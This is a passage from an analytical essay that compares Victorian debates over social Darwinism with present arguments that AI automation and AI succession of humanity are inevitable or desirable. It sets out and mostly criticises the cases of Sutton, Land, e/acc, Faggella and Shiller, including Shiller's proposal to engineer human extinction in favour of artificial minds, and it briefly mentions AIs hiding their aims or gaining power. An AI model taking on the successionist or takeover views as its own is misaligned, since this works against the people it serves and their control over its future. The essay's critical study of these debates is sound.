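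Sumner also warned that the more ambitious reforms would waste capital and "bring us all to poverty". So, like Spencer, he thought reformers could change the world a great deal. The two claims are consistent only if reformers can do great harm but hardly any good, which needs a separate argument. Hanson's position has a similar tension, since he says nobody has ever steered history but fears that somebody soon will.

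### Huxley's garden

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, who had defended Darwin for thirty years, accepted that competition had shaped human beings. In his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893), he denied that this gave anyone a reason to imitate it. He argued that the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist. "Fittest" means only best suited to the conditions, though it sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley concluded that society makes moral progress by "combating" the struggle for existence.

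In an introduction to *Evolution and Ethics* (1894), T. H. Huxley used a garden recently walled off from the wild downs near his house to explain how people could limit the struggle for existence. Outside the wall, the plants that suited the conditions survived. Inside it, the gardener changed the conditions to suit the plants he wanted, giving each one enough space and protecting it from frost. Plants could still improve without a struggle, because gardeners could breed from the best ones, as they had when they turned wild kale into cabbage. This partly answers Hanson's fear that a civilisation which ended competition would decay.

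Huxley wrote that without a gardener, weeds would retake the garden, and after a century or two little would be left except foundations. He saw two other threats that also appear in the modern debate. In a peaceful colony with plenty of food, the population would grow until people had to fight over the means of survival again. And people who followed the golden rule even towards thieves could survive only if their society protected them by punishing thieves. Without that protection, he wrote, "other people will be masters of the earth". Bostrom's taxing country has the same problem when its neighbour doesn't impose the tax.

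The critic Leslie Stephen replied in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893) that humanity might "get the worst of it" in a fight against nature. Huxley mostly agreed about the very long run, since he expected nature to take over again once the Earth became less hospitable. But he thought a worthy civilisation could last a long time before then, and that it justified the constant work.

### What happened to the reforms

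Spencer believed that government should only protect individual rights, and shouldn't educate children or care for the sick and poor, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer*. American governments in the 1890s came fairly close to this. Excluding schools and war veterans' pensions, they spent well under 1% of national income on poor relief, public health and similar help. Today such spending, including pensions, is around a fifth of national income.

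Labour law changed just as much. In 1905 the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that limited bakers to ten hours a day. By 1938 the United States had a national old-age pension, a minimum wage and federal limits on child labour. Leonard relates that the historian Richard Hofstadter wrote in 1944 that the sons of Spencer's admirers had seen the state grow beyond any Victorian individualist's "worst nightmare".

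This refutes Sumner's claim that reform could have only a slight effect. It also counts against his warning about poverty, at least for these reforms, because the countries that spend most on them are among the richest in the world. It is much weaker evidence about long-run selection.

One reason is that little time has passed. If the economy doubles every 15 years, it has doubled about nine times since 1894. A country whose reforms cut its growth rate by 5% would now be about a quarter smaller than an unreformed rival that started at the same size. Two world wars and a depression could easily hide a difference like that. Sumner refused to judge American democracy by its early success, because he thought political institutions needed more than a century or two to prove themselves. The same caution applies to the success of the reforms he opposed.

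The reforms may also have succeeded because they helped countries compete. Governments needed healthy, educated workers and soldiers, which is why Kulveit expects institutions to serve people less well once AI does the work. If this explains most of the reforms, they are poor evidence that people can resist competitive pressure. But it doesn't explain pensions, which are one of the largest items in most social budgets and go to people who have stopped working and won't be soldiers. Governments pay them largely because retired people and their families vote. This is some evidence that politics can protect people whose labour nobody needs, though only while they keep their political power.

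### A school or an insult?

Spencer's book relies on the inheritance of acquired abilities, and Sumner's essay relies on the growth of industrial organisation. Neither rests on natural selection. The two men came to be called "social Darwinists" mainly because of Hofstadter's *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944), which presented them as having used Darwin to defend free markets.

Leonard argues that Hofstadter took "social Darwinism", which was already an insult, and applied it to defenders of free markets. Before 1944 the term usually referred to arguments for war or conflict between races, and both Spencer and Sumner opposed militarism. American businessmen who defended free markets usually appealed to religion, the common good or stories of self-made men, and rarely to Darwin. Leonard reports that only 49 articles in a large database of academic journals used the term between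 1916 and 1943, compared with 4,258 from 1944 to 2007. After adjusting for the growth in the number of articles, the term was seven or eight times as common in the later period. The historian Robert Bannister found that *The New York Times* had used it only four times by 1940.

Hodgson (2024), in *Social Darwinism Revisited*, repeated the search in several languages and found 126 uses of the term up to 1939, most of them not in English and almost all by critics. According to Hodgson, the first person to describe Sumner as a social Darwinist was Bernhard Stern, an American Marxist, in 1933. He thinks that the Great Depression and sympathy for the Soviet Union made people more willing to attack capitalism as social Darwinism.

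Other scholars, including O'Connell and Ruse in *Social Darwinism* (2021), still treat social Darwinism as a real tradition. Hodgson objects that they decide in advance what the term means and then look for people who fit. The complaint is fair, but counting uses of the label can't show that nobody held the ideas, as Leonard accepts. Sumner did sometimes defend millionaires as products of natural selection. The accusation is also older than Hofstadter. In 1880 the French anarchist Émile Gautier used the term against people who cited Darwin in support of capitalism, and Bannister's *The Survival of the Fittest Is Our Doctrine* describes American reformers making the same charge in the late nineteenth century. Most likely, some people did argue this way, but they were never a movement, and Spencer and Sumner were not especially good examples.

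In his conclusion, Hofstadter denied that Darwinism had to be a defence of competition or force. The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin had used Darwin's theory just as logically to argue for cooperation. Similarly, variation, inheritance and unequal success among AI agents are enough to show that some trait will spread, but not whether it will be honesty or deceit.

### The reformers who wanted to breed people

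Many of the reformers who opposed Spencer and Sumner wanted to direct selection rather than leave it alone. Leonard's *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism* finds that the social scientists who led the campaign for labour reform were especially attracted to eugenics, the attempt to control human heredity by deciding who should have children. The sociologist Lester Ward, one of Sumner's main critics, asked in 1891, "May not men and women be selected as well as sheep and horses?" Ward later criticised eugenics, but American states went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people, many without their consent.

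Huxley had argued in 1894 that such a programme would fail because it would need a breeder far wiser than the people being bred, and no such breeder existed. He doubted that even the keenest judge of character could pick out the future good citizens from a hundred children, because many qualities appear only under the demands of adult life. He also feared that people who grew used to getting rid of the weak would lose the sympathy that holds a society together.

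The moral objection to eugenics doesn't apply directly to AI, because withdrawing a dishonest program doesn't wrong it the way sterilisation wrongs a person, unless the program has interests of its own. Huxley's point about judgement still applies, because a developer choosing which models to keep has to judge them before the situations that matter most have arisen.

Some proposals for stopping selection would also control people. A central government could limit births to prevent the return to poverty that Hanson predicts, but it would then decide who may have children and how many. Taxes on certain kinds of growth and courts that punish fraud change what succeeds without giving anyone that power.

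### Popper's case against historicism

The philosopher Karl Popper used "historicism" to mean the belief that history follows laws that make its course predictable. He attacked it in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), partly because fascists and communists had both claimed that history was on their side.

Popper distinguished trends from laws. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, but a trend describes what has happened in one place for a time, and it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. A population, for example, may grow for centuries and then shrink within a few decades. The evolution of life on Earth is also a single series of events, so nobody can compare it with others like it to find a law that gives their direction.

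His second argument concerns knowledge:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover later, since predicting a discovery in full would mean making it now.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Machine learning, which overtook the brain emulations that Hanson had expected to come first, is an example of the problem.

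Popper's third objection is moral. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he criticised people who choose their side by predicting which one will win. He saw this as a version of "might is right" based on future power. Someone who is sure that a tyrant will win can still decide to fight the tyrant.

Popper accepted predictions of what will happen in a society under stated conditions, which economists often make. Much of Hanson's work has this form, such as his claim that wages will fall close to the cost of running a worker if workers can be copied cheaply and markets are competitive. A critic who calls this claim historicism still has to find a mistake in the economics or show that the conditions won't hold.

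But the "if" needs support too, and the modern argument often relies on trends to support it: competition has lasted for billions of years, so it will continue, and nobody has ever steered history, so nobody will. Popper's first objection applies to both inferences and to Hanson's extrapolation from two earlier jumps in growth. It also applies when technological determinists infer from past inventions that AI will inevitably take over all work.

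The argument from knowledge is strongest when applied to the next century or so. New discoveries might make it easier to detect lying agents or check that rivals are keeping a treaty, or they might make attack much easier than defence. The argument is weak against Hanson's race across the galaxy, which assumes that technology has stopped improving, because the first step of Popper's argument no longer holds if there is nothing left to discover.

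Popper's reasoning also poses a problem for interventionists, who can't promise that the technology their treaties need will arrive in time. He distrusted plans to remake a whole society at once, because planners couldn't tell which change caused which result. He preferred small reforms that people could test and reverse. Liability rules for AI agents fit that description, but Bostrom's single world authority would be very hard to reverse.

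### Moore on "good" and "more evolved"

The philosopher G. E. Moore made a more basic objection to Spencer in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought Spencer had slipped from calling some conduct "more evolved" to calling it better, as if the two meant the same. Moore's test was to ask whether what is more evolved is good. If "good" meant "more evolved", the question would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried, but people can sensibly ask it and disagree about the answer. Moore added that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of whatever is fittest to survive, which need not serve any good purpose.

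Later philosophers found a weakness in this test. Someone who understands the word "water" can sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, even though it is. So goodness could be a natural property even though the question seems open. But chemists needed evidence that water is H₂O, and someone who believes that goodness is evolutionary success would need evidence too. Hofstadter begins his conclusion with the philosopher William James's remark that valuing survival for its own sake is "the strangest intellectual stopping place" ever proposed.

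Someone could accept Moore's objection and still welcome the replacement of humanity by AI for another reason, such as a belief that AIs would be happier or wiser than humans. They would have to defend that belief directly, because a forecast that AIs will outcompete humans does not support it.

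## The Mechanize essay: the claim that full automation cannot be avoided

Sumner's image of history as a river has reappeared in the debate about AI and work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley by the easiest route. They argue that barriers can only delay it. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers who want to help "accelerate the inevitable".

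Barnett and colleagues start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. They call the whole set of these dependencies the "tech tree" and believe people discover it rather than design it. In their view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now.

The essay then argues that people can't refuse a technology for long if it gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage. AI that replaces workers would give such an advantage, because AI that only helps a worker still needs the worker. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. The essay concludes that full automation will come, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or leave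 that to others. It favours hastening automation, on the grounds that this will bring great wealth and much longer lives.

The argument makes three claims that need different evidence: that someone will invent AI able to do every job, that people will then use it everywhere without limit, and that delaying it or changing what happens before it arrives would achieve little. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the other two.

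### Invention

In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, but that nobody can know in advance what it will be. Popper's objection to predicting history is also based on this unpredictability.

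A list like this can't include inventions people could have made but never did, so it doesn't show how often a possible technology fails to appear. Hall and Héroult also worked from the same chemistry, in countries that both wanted cheap metal. Either man could have replaced the other, but their story doesn't show what would have happened if both countries had decided against aluminium.

Suppose ten teams work separately on the same invention, and each alone would need ten years on average. If their chances of success are equal and constant over time, the first success comes after one year on average. If one team gives up, the average wait grows by about six weeks. If nine give up, it rises to ten years.

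An engineer who refuses to work on automation may therefore delay it very little, while an agreement that covers most of the world's AI developers could delay it a great deal. Barnett and colleagues infer that because one refusal has little effect, all refusals together would also have little effect. That inference depends on coordination fatalism, which simultaneous inventions do not support.

Isolated civilisations are a better test, because whole societies developed separately. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separation, they found irrigated farms, cities laid out on grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. *Progression of the Inevitable* lists such parallels as one of three kinds of evidence that technology follows a set path, along with simultaneous invention and steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number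 of transistors on a chip. It concedes that indisputable proof would require rerunning history.

The evidence on whether evolution repeats itself is mixed. Barnett and colleagues point out that octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved very similar eyes. But when Lenski reran evolution on a small scale with 12 initially identical populations of bacteria, only one evolved the ability to use citrate.

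The evidence from human history is mixed too. Drago's *Technocalvinism* compares the essay to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance whom to save. Drago, whose company builds AI meant to serve individual users, points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys and built long paved roads but had no carts. They also had no oxen or horses, which made carts less useful, though Drago answers that people could have pushed them. Either way, a society can invent something and barely use it. Convergence can also take a very long time. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than 2,000 years before Mesoamerica.

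With AI, the wait seems much shorter. Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained the model about two years later, in 2022.

### Adoption without limit

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have rejected some technologies. They argue that the United States could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price, whereas nuclear weapons have no substitute and many countries built them. Barnett and colleagues count human cloning as an apparent exception, but say it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

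The Mechanize essay also lists controls that failed. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain couldn't keep smugglers from taking its machine designs abroad, and American limits on encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. The list leaves out some successes, such as China keeping silk-making from spreading west for centuries even though the secret was very valuable.

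Drago objects that nothing could refute this theory, since anyone can say afterwards that an abandoned technology offered no decisive advantage. The objection is much weaker if people estimate the advantage beforehand. People would have estimated that nuclear weapons offered a decisive advantage, yet most countries have none and nobody has used one in war since 1945, which makes them an awkward example for the essay.

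Full automation likewise requires much more than capable AI. A country could use AI in its factories and laboratories and still insist on human judges, nurses or teachers. If a rule made its economy 10% smaller without slowing growth, the country would stay 10% behind its rivals, but under the growth formula, a rule that slowed growth would leave it further behind every year.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation of why refusal often fails. In a 2015 paper, he defended a version of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society and develops along a path that human choices hardly alter. Historians who study an invention closely see people arguing and choosing, while those who look at whole centuries see trends that nobody chose. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe compares the close view to studying waves, which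 wind and thrown stones explain, and the long view to studying tides, which the Moon explains.

Dafoe says that a new technology opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Any group may ignore the technology, but if another group gains wealth or power from it, the rest must eventually adopt it or risk losing their resources. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, similarly argue that leaders of modern states do more to speed up adoption when they fear attack or coercion.

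Dafoe's main example is Japan. Its Tokugawa rulers, who came to power in the early 1600s, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Historians disagree about how completely Japan gave up guns, but its weapons fell far behind those of the West. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannon and promised to come back with more ships. Japan's government fell within 15 years, and the new one set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

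Japan could refuse a new technology for as long as the sea kept stronger powers away. The pressure to adopt a technology therefore varies with conditions, and Dafoe says that military competition has declined a good deal in modern times. The pressure would also stop forcing adoption if all the strong powers agreed not to adopt. Barnett and colleagues warn that any nation that rejects AI will quickly fall far behind, which is a good argument against refusing alone. It doesn't apply to limits that every major power accepts, or to a country that can defend itself well enough to ignore its rivals, and Assadi takes both possibilities seriously.

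Kulveit accepts that humanity isn't yet good at acting as a single agent, but objects that the essay ignores the chance that humanity will get better at it. A civilisation that acted more deliberately could choose its own path of technological development. Kulveit therefore sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build AI that makes human labour worthless. Those building coordination tools may well be too slow, since political cooperation has grown over centuries and AI may transform work within decades. In 2023, though, Barnett himself suggested that people might use AI to foresee a gradual loss of control and learn how to prevent it.

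### Timing and order

Barnett and colleagues can't consistently treat timing as unimportant, because their case for speed depends on it. They expect automation to produce cures that could extend billions of lives, so every year of delay would do harm. But if a year matters that much, a year spent preparing could matter too. They would have to show that the lives saved by hurrying outweigh the added risks, but they spend most of the essay arguing that automation is coming and only two paragraphs on why it would be good.

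*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply that accepts much of the determinism, criticises the same gap. It starts from the idea that how people produce things affects how they live together. Rice farmers, for example, need shared irrigation, while a single family can manage a wheat farm. The same logic leads to Kulveit's worry about governments that no longer need their citizens' labour. The reply adds that countries can reach the same outcome in very different ways. Britain was going to lose its empire eventually, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead.

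People may need time mainly to protect their incomes. Drago points out that Barnett has estimated a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Mechanize replies that governments already redistribute income on a vast scale. But they do so partly because workers and voters can put pressure on them, so it would be safer to settle people's claims to income before their labour loses its value.

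The order in which technologies arrive may matter as much as how fast they arrive. "Differential technological development" means trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which engineers could have invented before the car. Drago sees no reason why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them.

Solar power is Drago's main historical example. Governments and investors supported it while it was too expensive to compete, it became cheaper as production grew, and it now competes with fossil fuels. The Mechanize essay uses nuclear power to argue that people can refuse a technology that has a good substitute. If so, one strategy is to try to create the substitute, as happened with solar power.

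Drago wants developers to do this with AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. The comparison with solar power is weaker here because solar panels can improve without making coal plants better, while a better AI assistant is usually also a better replacement for the worker. Drago also relied on the poor quality of AI agents in 2025, but they have improved a great deal since.

Dafoe supports differential development but told 80,000 Hours he sees good reasons to doubt how well it works. It requires finding two workable paths, including one that others are neglecting, and predicting where each will lead. He thinks people often overstate path dependence in technology, because the more practical design tends to win regardless of which one people invested in first.

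Markets may also produce safer technology on their own. Safety-minded researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, but Dafoe guesses that companies might have solved the same problem about two years later without them. He would concentrate on problems that customers won't pay anyone to solve in time, such as advanced AIs that hide their aims.

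### Belief in inevitability

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the modern idea of an unavoidable AI transformation to the computer scientist Vernor Vinge. In 1983 Vinge wrote that a "singularity", a point when technology changes too fast for people to follow, was more certain than how it would happen. Ten years later he added competition as a cause, arguing that the stakes would be so high that people would do anything to get there first.

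Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who consider such a transformation certain from those who, like Bostrom, consider it only likely. They suspect that the cautious writers get some of their confidence from those who are certain. Bostrom, for instance, relied on surveys of experts, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveyors had organised, so many of them may already have taken the idea seriously.

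Fisher and Severini's main warning, in January 2025, was that the belief that powerful AI is inevitable could be largely self-fulfilling. If enough powerful companies and governments believe it, each has a reason to race for powerful AI, and the race makes it more likely. Some of the doubts about AI's abilities that they reported now look dated, but the warning doesn't depend on those doubts.

Drago sees a contradiction in recruiting people to bring about something inevitable, and compares it to Marx writing a pamphlet to start a revolution he thought history guaranteed. Chrysippus could have answered that the pamphlet and the revolution are co-fated, like calling the doctor and the patient's recovery. But anyone who gives that answer admits that the outcome depends on what people do, so they can't also say it will be the same whatever people choose.

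## Successionism: the claim that AI will replace humanity and should

The Mechanize essay says that automation will make people richer and longer-lived. Successionists expect AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, and they consider this acceptable or good. People can accept the forecast without the value judgement, or the value judgement without the forecast. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), someone who builds AI at a big lab predicts that an AI will rule everyone, because nobody can now stop superintelligence, but says "It's not my preferred outcome". The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that people should choose to be replaced, but he doesn't claim that replacement is inevitable.

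### Sutton's four steps

In *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Richard Sutton gives a four-part argument that succession is inevitable. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. His steps are:

1. No government or organisation dominates the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
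2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton considers all four "clear and sure to happen", and the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, accepts them. Someone who was 90% sure of each, given the ones before it, would be 66% sure of the conclusion.

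Sutton's argument depends on the current lack of a world authority continuing. It also depends on countries not agreeing to limit AI, which a few of them could do without agreeing on how to run the world. Sutton would prefer that they didn't. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety" and favours decentralised cooperation, so he is urging people to preserve a condition that his own argument assumes.

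Sutton gives researchers a 10% chance of deeply understanding intelligence by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, as Jin Yezi (2026) reported for the Chinese news site Yicai. Developers might reach superintelligence without that understanding, since they already train models without knowing how those models do much of what they do. Nobody has found a reason why AI could not exceed human intelligence.

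The step from intelligence to power is the weakest in Sutton's argument, and he doesn't defend it separately. The most intelligent people rarely rule. Physicists designed the atomic bomb, but politicians and generals decided what to do with it. Sutton himself remarks that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, and this is hardly because they are less intelligent than the people who have that influence.

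Comparing species gives more support to the inference from intelligence to power, since humans control the fate of chimpanzees. But people about as clever as we are lived as scattered foragers for tens of thousands of years. Humans owe much of their power to shared knowledge and cooperation as well as to individual brains. Patel mentions the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, which takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so each generation had to learn them from its elders. AIs may also be good at sharing knowledge and cooperating. Sutton imagines them sending out copies of themselves to learn things and report back.

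Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". The rest of that ability includes money, machinery, allies and legal rights. Today's agents own nothing, so the wealth they produce goes to their owners. If that continued, power would go to the people with the best AI. Sutton's conclusion allows for this, because it covers "AI-enabled, augmented humans" as well as AIs. That makes the forecast safer but much less dramatic, since it could come true even if people still made the decisions.

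AIs could gain power of their own if their owners handed them more and more decisions for fear of losing to rivals who did so. Hendrycks and Kulveit worry about this. Succession would then depend on people failing to agree on limits, so Sutton's argument relies on coordination fatalism, the belief that they will fail, as well as on a claim about intelligence.

### Why Sutton welcomes it

Sutton gives several reasons to be glad about succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he thinks building intelligent machines would mean they had succeeded. He also considers the change from "the point of view of the universe", whose history he divides into four stages: dust, stars, life and now designed beings. Parents can produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, but he argues that designers would understand the minds they made and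 could deliberately improve them.

This is a reason to welcome minds that people understand, so it won't apply if developers reach superintelligence by training models they don't understand. Moore might also have objected to Sutton that a new stage in cosmic history could be important without being good.

Sutton also thinks the present situation is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel answers that a Russian in the 1900s could have been right to want change, but should have asked what kind before supporting a revolution. Sutton says people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as something to fear. Patel replies that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human too and people would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them.

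Sutton accepts that some forms of succession would be bad, and he wants change to be voluntary. He also warns that an AI that absorbed what its copies had learned might take in viruses or hidden goals and lose its own mind. A successor might therefore change after people had approved of it.

Change can't easily be both voluntary and inevitable. It is voluntary only if people can refuse, and if enough of them refuse, succession doesn't happen. Sutton could reply that individuals may stay out while the rest of the world changes, but they would then need reliable protection from far more powerful neighbours, and his argument gives no reason to expect that protection.

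### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an earlier case for succession in *Mind Children* (1988), which describes a "postbiological" world where humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He argued that genes once carried nearly everything one generation passed to the next, but that culture now carries much of it and has changed far faster than genes can since the invention of printing. In his view, once machines can maintain and extend that culture without help, it will no longer depend on human bodies.

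In his 1993 article *The Age of Robots*, Moravec compared the best computer-controlled robots of the time to simple invertebrates. He expected robots to pass through stages resembling reptiles, mammals and primates, and eventually to reason like humans. But AI models learned difficult mathematics before robots could move as well as a squirrel. Researchers call this mismatch Moravec's paradox, because he was among those who had noticed that reasoning is easier to automate than movement.

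Like Hanson, Moravec regards AIs as descendants, so Kulveit's worry that culture will stop benefiting people once it no longer depends on them also applies to Moravec's forecast.

Moravec wrote that, depending on one's point of view, people would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed themselves into something new. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, treats these as rival programmes: some people want new AIs to displace humanity, while others want to become digital beings themselves. The investor Peter Thiel, for instance, hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, then said yes and added that he wanted people to be able to change their whole bodies. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, compares such ambitions to eugenics. Torres opposes both programmes and expects either to end our species,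 because even transformed humans would have no use for ordinary ones. This prediction assumes that the powerful keep only what is useful to them, which Hanson's examples of law and property call into question.

### Nick Land and "Moloch"

The British philosopher Nick Land argues that competition will override every value except intelligence itself. In a 2013 blog post, *Against Orthogonality*, he attacks the view, which Bostrom defends, that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Land points out that an agent has reasons to improve itself whatever its other goals. He argues that an agent that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will beat one that uses it for anything else. Land doesn't think human values give anyone grounds to object to this outcome.

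Christiano's patient agents are a counterexample, because they can improve themselves just as hard as Land's agent and pursue their other goals later. Land's conclusion follows only if having another goal slows an agent down, or if the competition never ends.

Scott Alexander wrote *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) partly against Land. He uses Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, as a name for competition that makes everyone give up something they value. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand wipes out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If every farm uses one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. Every farmer has the same reason to switch off, and if they all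 do, they earn nothing.

Alexander agrees with Land that competition of this kind, helped by technology, could destroy nearly everything people care about. He sees no point in submitting to it, because it would destroy its supporters too. Instead, he wants people to build a superintelligence that has human values and is strong enough to end the competition everywhere. Such a superintelligence would be a version of Bostrom's singleton and share its dangers. According to Teslo, Alexander has recently written that he would let an AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that its values were good. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI's values were good. Alexander still differs from Land, because he would give up control only to an AI that cared about people.

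### An appeal to thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is an online movement that began in 2022 and whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. Its pseudonymous founders argued in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that thermodynamics favours matter that gets better at capturing usable energy and giving it off as heat. Life does this, and intelligent civilisations do it on a larger scale. The founders therefore urged people to follow the "will of the universe", and they had no particular loyalty to biological life.

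They drew on the physicist Jeremy England, who in 2013 derived a minimum cost for self-copying. If something copies itself at a rate g and its copies fall apart at a rate δ, each act of copying must increase total entropy (roughly, how spread out energy is) by at least

ln(g/δ),

in units of Boltzmann's constant. Something that copies itself a million times faster than it falls apart must therefore produce at least 13.8 units. England's formula limits how cheaply things can copy themselves. It doesn't imply that whatever gives off the most heat will win.

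Even if the tendency is real, it doesn't follow that people should want it to continue. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as human civilisation uses, and nobody thinks it is 20 trillion times as valuable. Accelerationists can answer that they care about intelligent uses of energy, but then they are valuing intelligence, and thermodynamics doesn't justify that choice.

### Faggella's worthy successor

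Daniel Faggella, the podcast host who summarised Hanson's warning about cultural drift, would accept only a "worthy successor", which he defines as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. It must be conscious and keep expanding "potentia", his term for roughly the whole range of abilities that living things use to survive and act. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a former believer who now disagrees, understands potentia as "the spark of life".

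These conditions conflict with accepting whichever AIs win. Competition rewards growth, and the society of unconscious modules that Bostrom describes could grow very well. Anyone who wants a worthy successor must therefore influence which AIs developers build, and Faggella has called for international governance of AI. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, so by Faggella's own standard it is too early to hand over the world.

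His other condition is hard to apply because "potentia" is vague, and more precise substitutes can be worse. By one standard mathematical measure, for example, a string of random digits is as complex as a string can be, but nobody would want a universe of random noise.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) makes the academic case for successionism. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally important feature of natural ones, including consciousness, and that designers can leave out human faults such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

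Most people think it would be wrong to gain a little now by making future generations much worse off. Shiller argues that they should also accept a small loss now to make future generations much better off. Choices about the distant future change who will exist, so they rarely make any particular person better or worse off. Shiller therefore thinks it doesn't matter here whether harming people is worse than failing to help them, because the only choice is between futures with more well-being and futures with less.

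He concludes that if artificial lives would be much better than human ones and use fewer resources, people should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to artificial minds. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and people who wanted children could still have them. If each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

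Shiller argues that even if struggle and imperfection make human lives better, designers could give artificial minds whatever imperfections are good for them, and humans are unlikely to have exactly the right ones by luck. He expects building new minds to be easier than perfecting human bodies. He also responds to people who value humanity for adding to the world's diversity, arguing that artificial minds could vary far more and that a few small human communities could remain.

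Keeping those communities would take few resources, which weakens the case for extinction. If artificial minds could use the solar energy that misses the Earth, they could leave the whole planet to humans while giving up almost no energy. Artificial minds may also be less efficient than Shiller expects. Constantin reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) that Sutton has left the programmer John Carmack's company to build an AI that runs on about 20 watts. That is roughly what a human brain uses, and it is still only a goal.

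Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether artificial minds are conscious. Suppose an artificial life is k times as good as the human life it replaces if the machine is conscious, and worth nothing if it isn't. Replacement then has the higher expected value only if the probability of consciousness is above 1/k. The threshold is 50% for lives twice as good and 10% for lives ten times as good, so a successionist who imagines vastly better lives can accept a lot of doubt. But the calculation leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, which matters because nobody would be left to correct the mistake if people died out and the machines felt nothing.

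### The charge of prejudice

Successionists object that preferring humans is a form of bias. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, according to a report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Musk said that he was indeed pro-human. Shiller argues that attachment to our own kind also leads to bias in favour of our own sex or race, and that people should set this attachment aside when they judge his argument.

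The charge is fair against anyone who thinks a conscious machine's pain matters less because the machine is made of silicon, but much weaker against someone who merely wants humanity to continue. Parents can admit that a neighbour's child is cleverer and happier than their own and still refuse to swap. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery prefers a future in which our actual descendants settle other planets, even if they do it more slowly and produce less total well-being. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of loyalty in *The Human Prejudice*, arguing that the universe has no point of view from which humans or anything else could matter. If Williams was right, Sutton can't appeal to such a point of view either.

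Shiller could reply that racists also call their preference loyalty. But unlike racism, which harms existing people, declining to create a successor harms nobody. This defence will weaken if developers create conscious AIs whose interests conflict with ours. People would then owe those AIs decent treatment, but that wouldn't oblige humanity to die out.

### Support and consent in 2026

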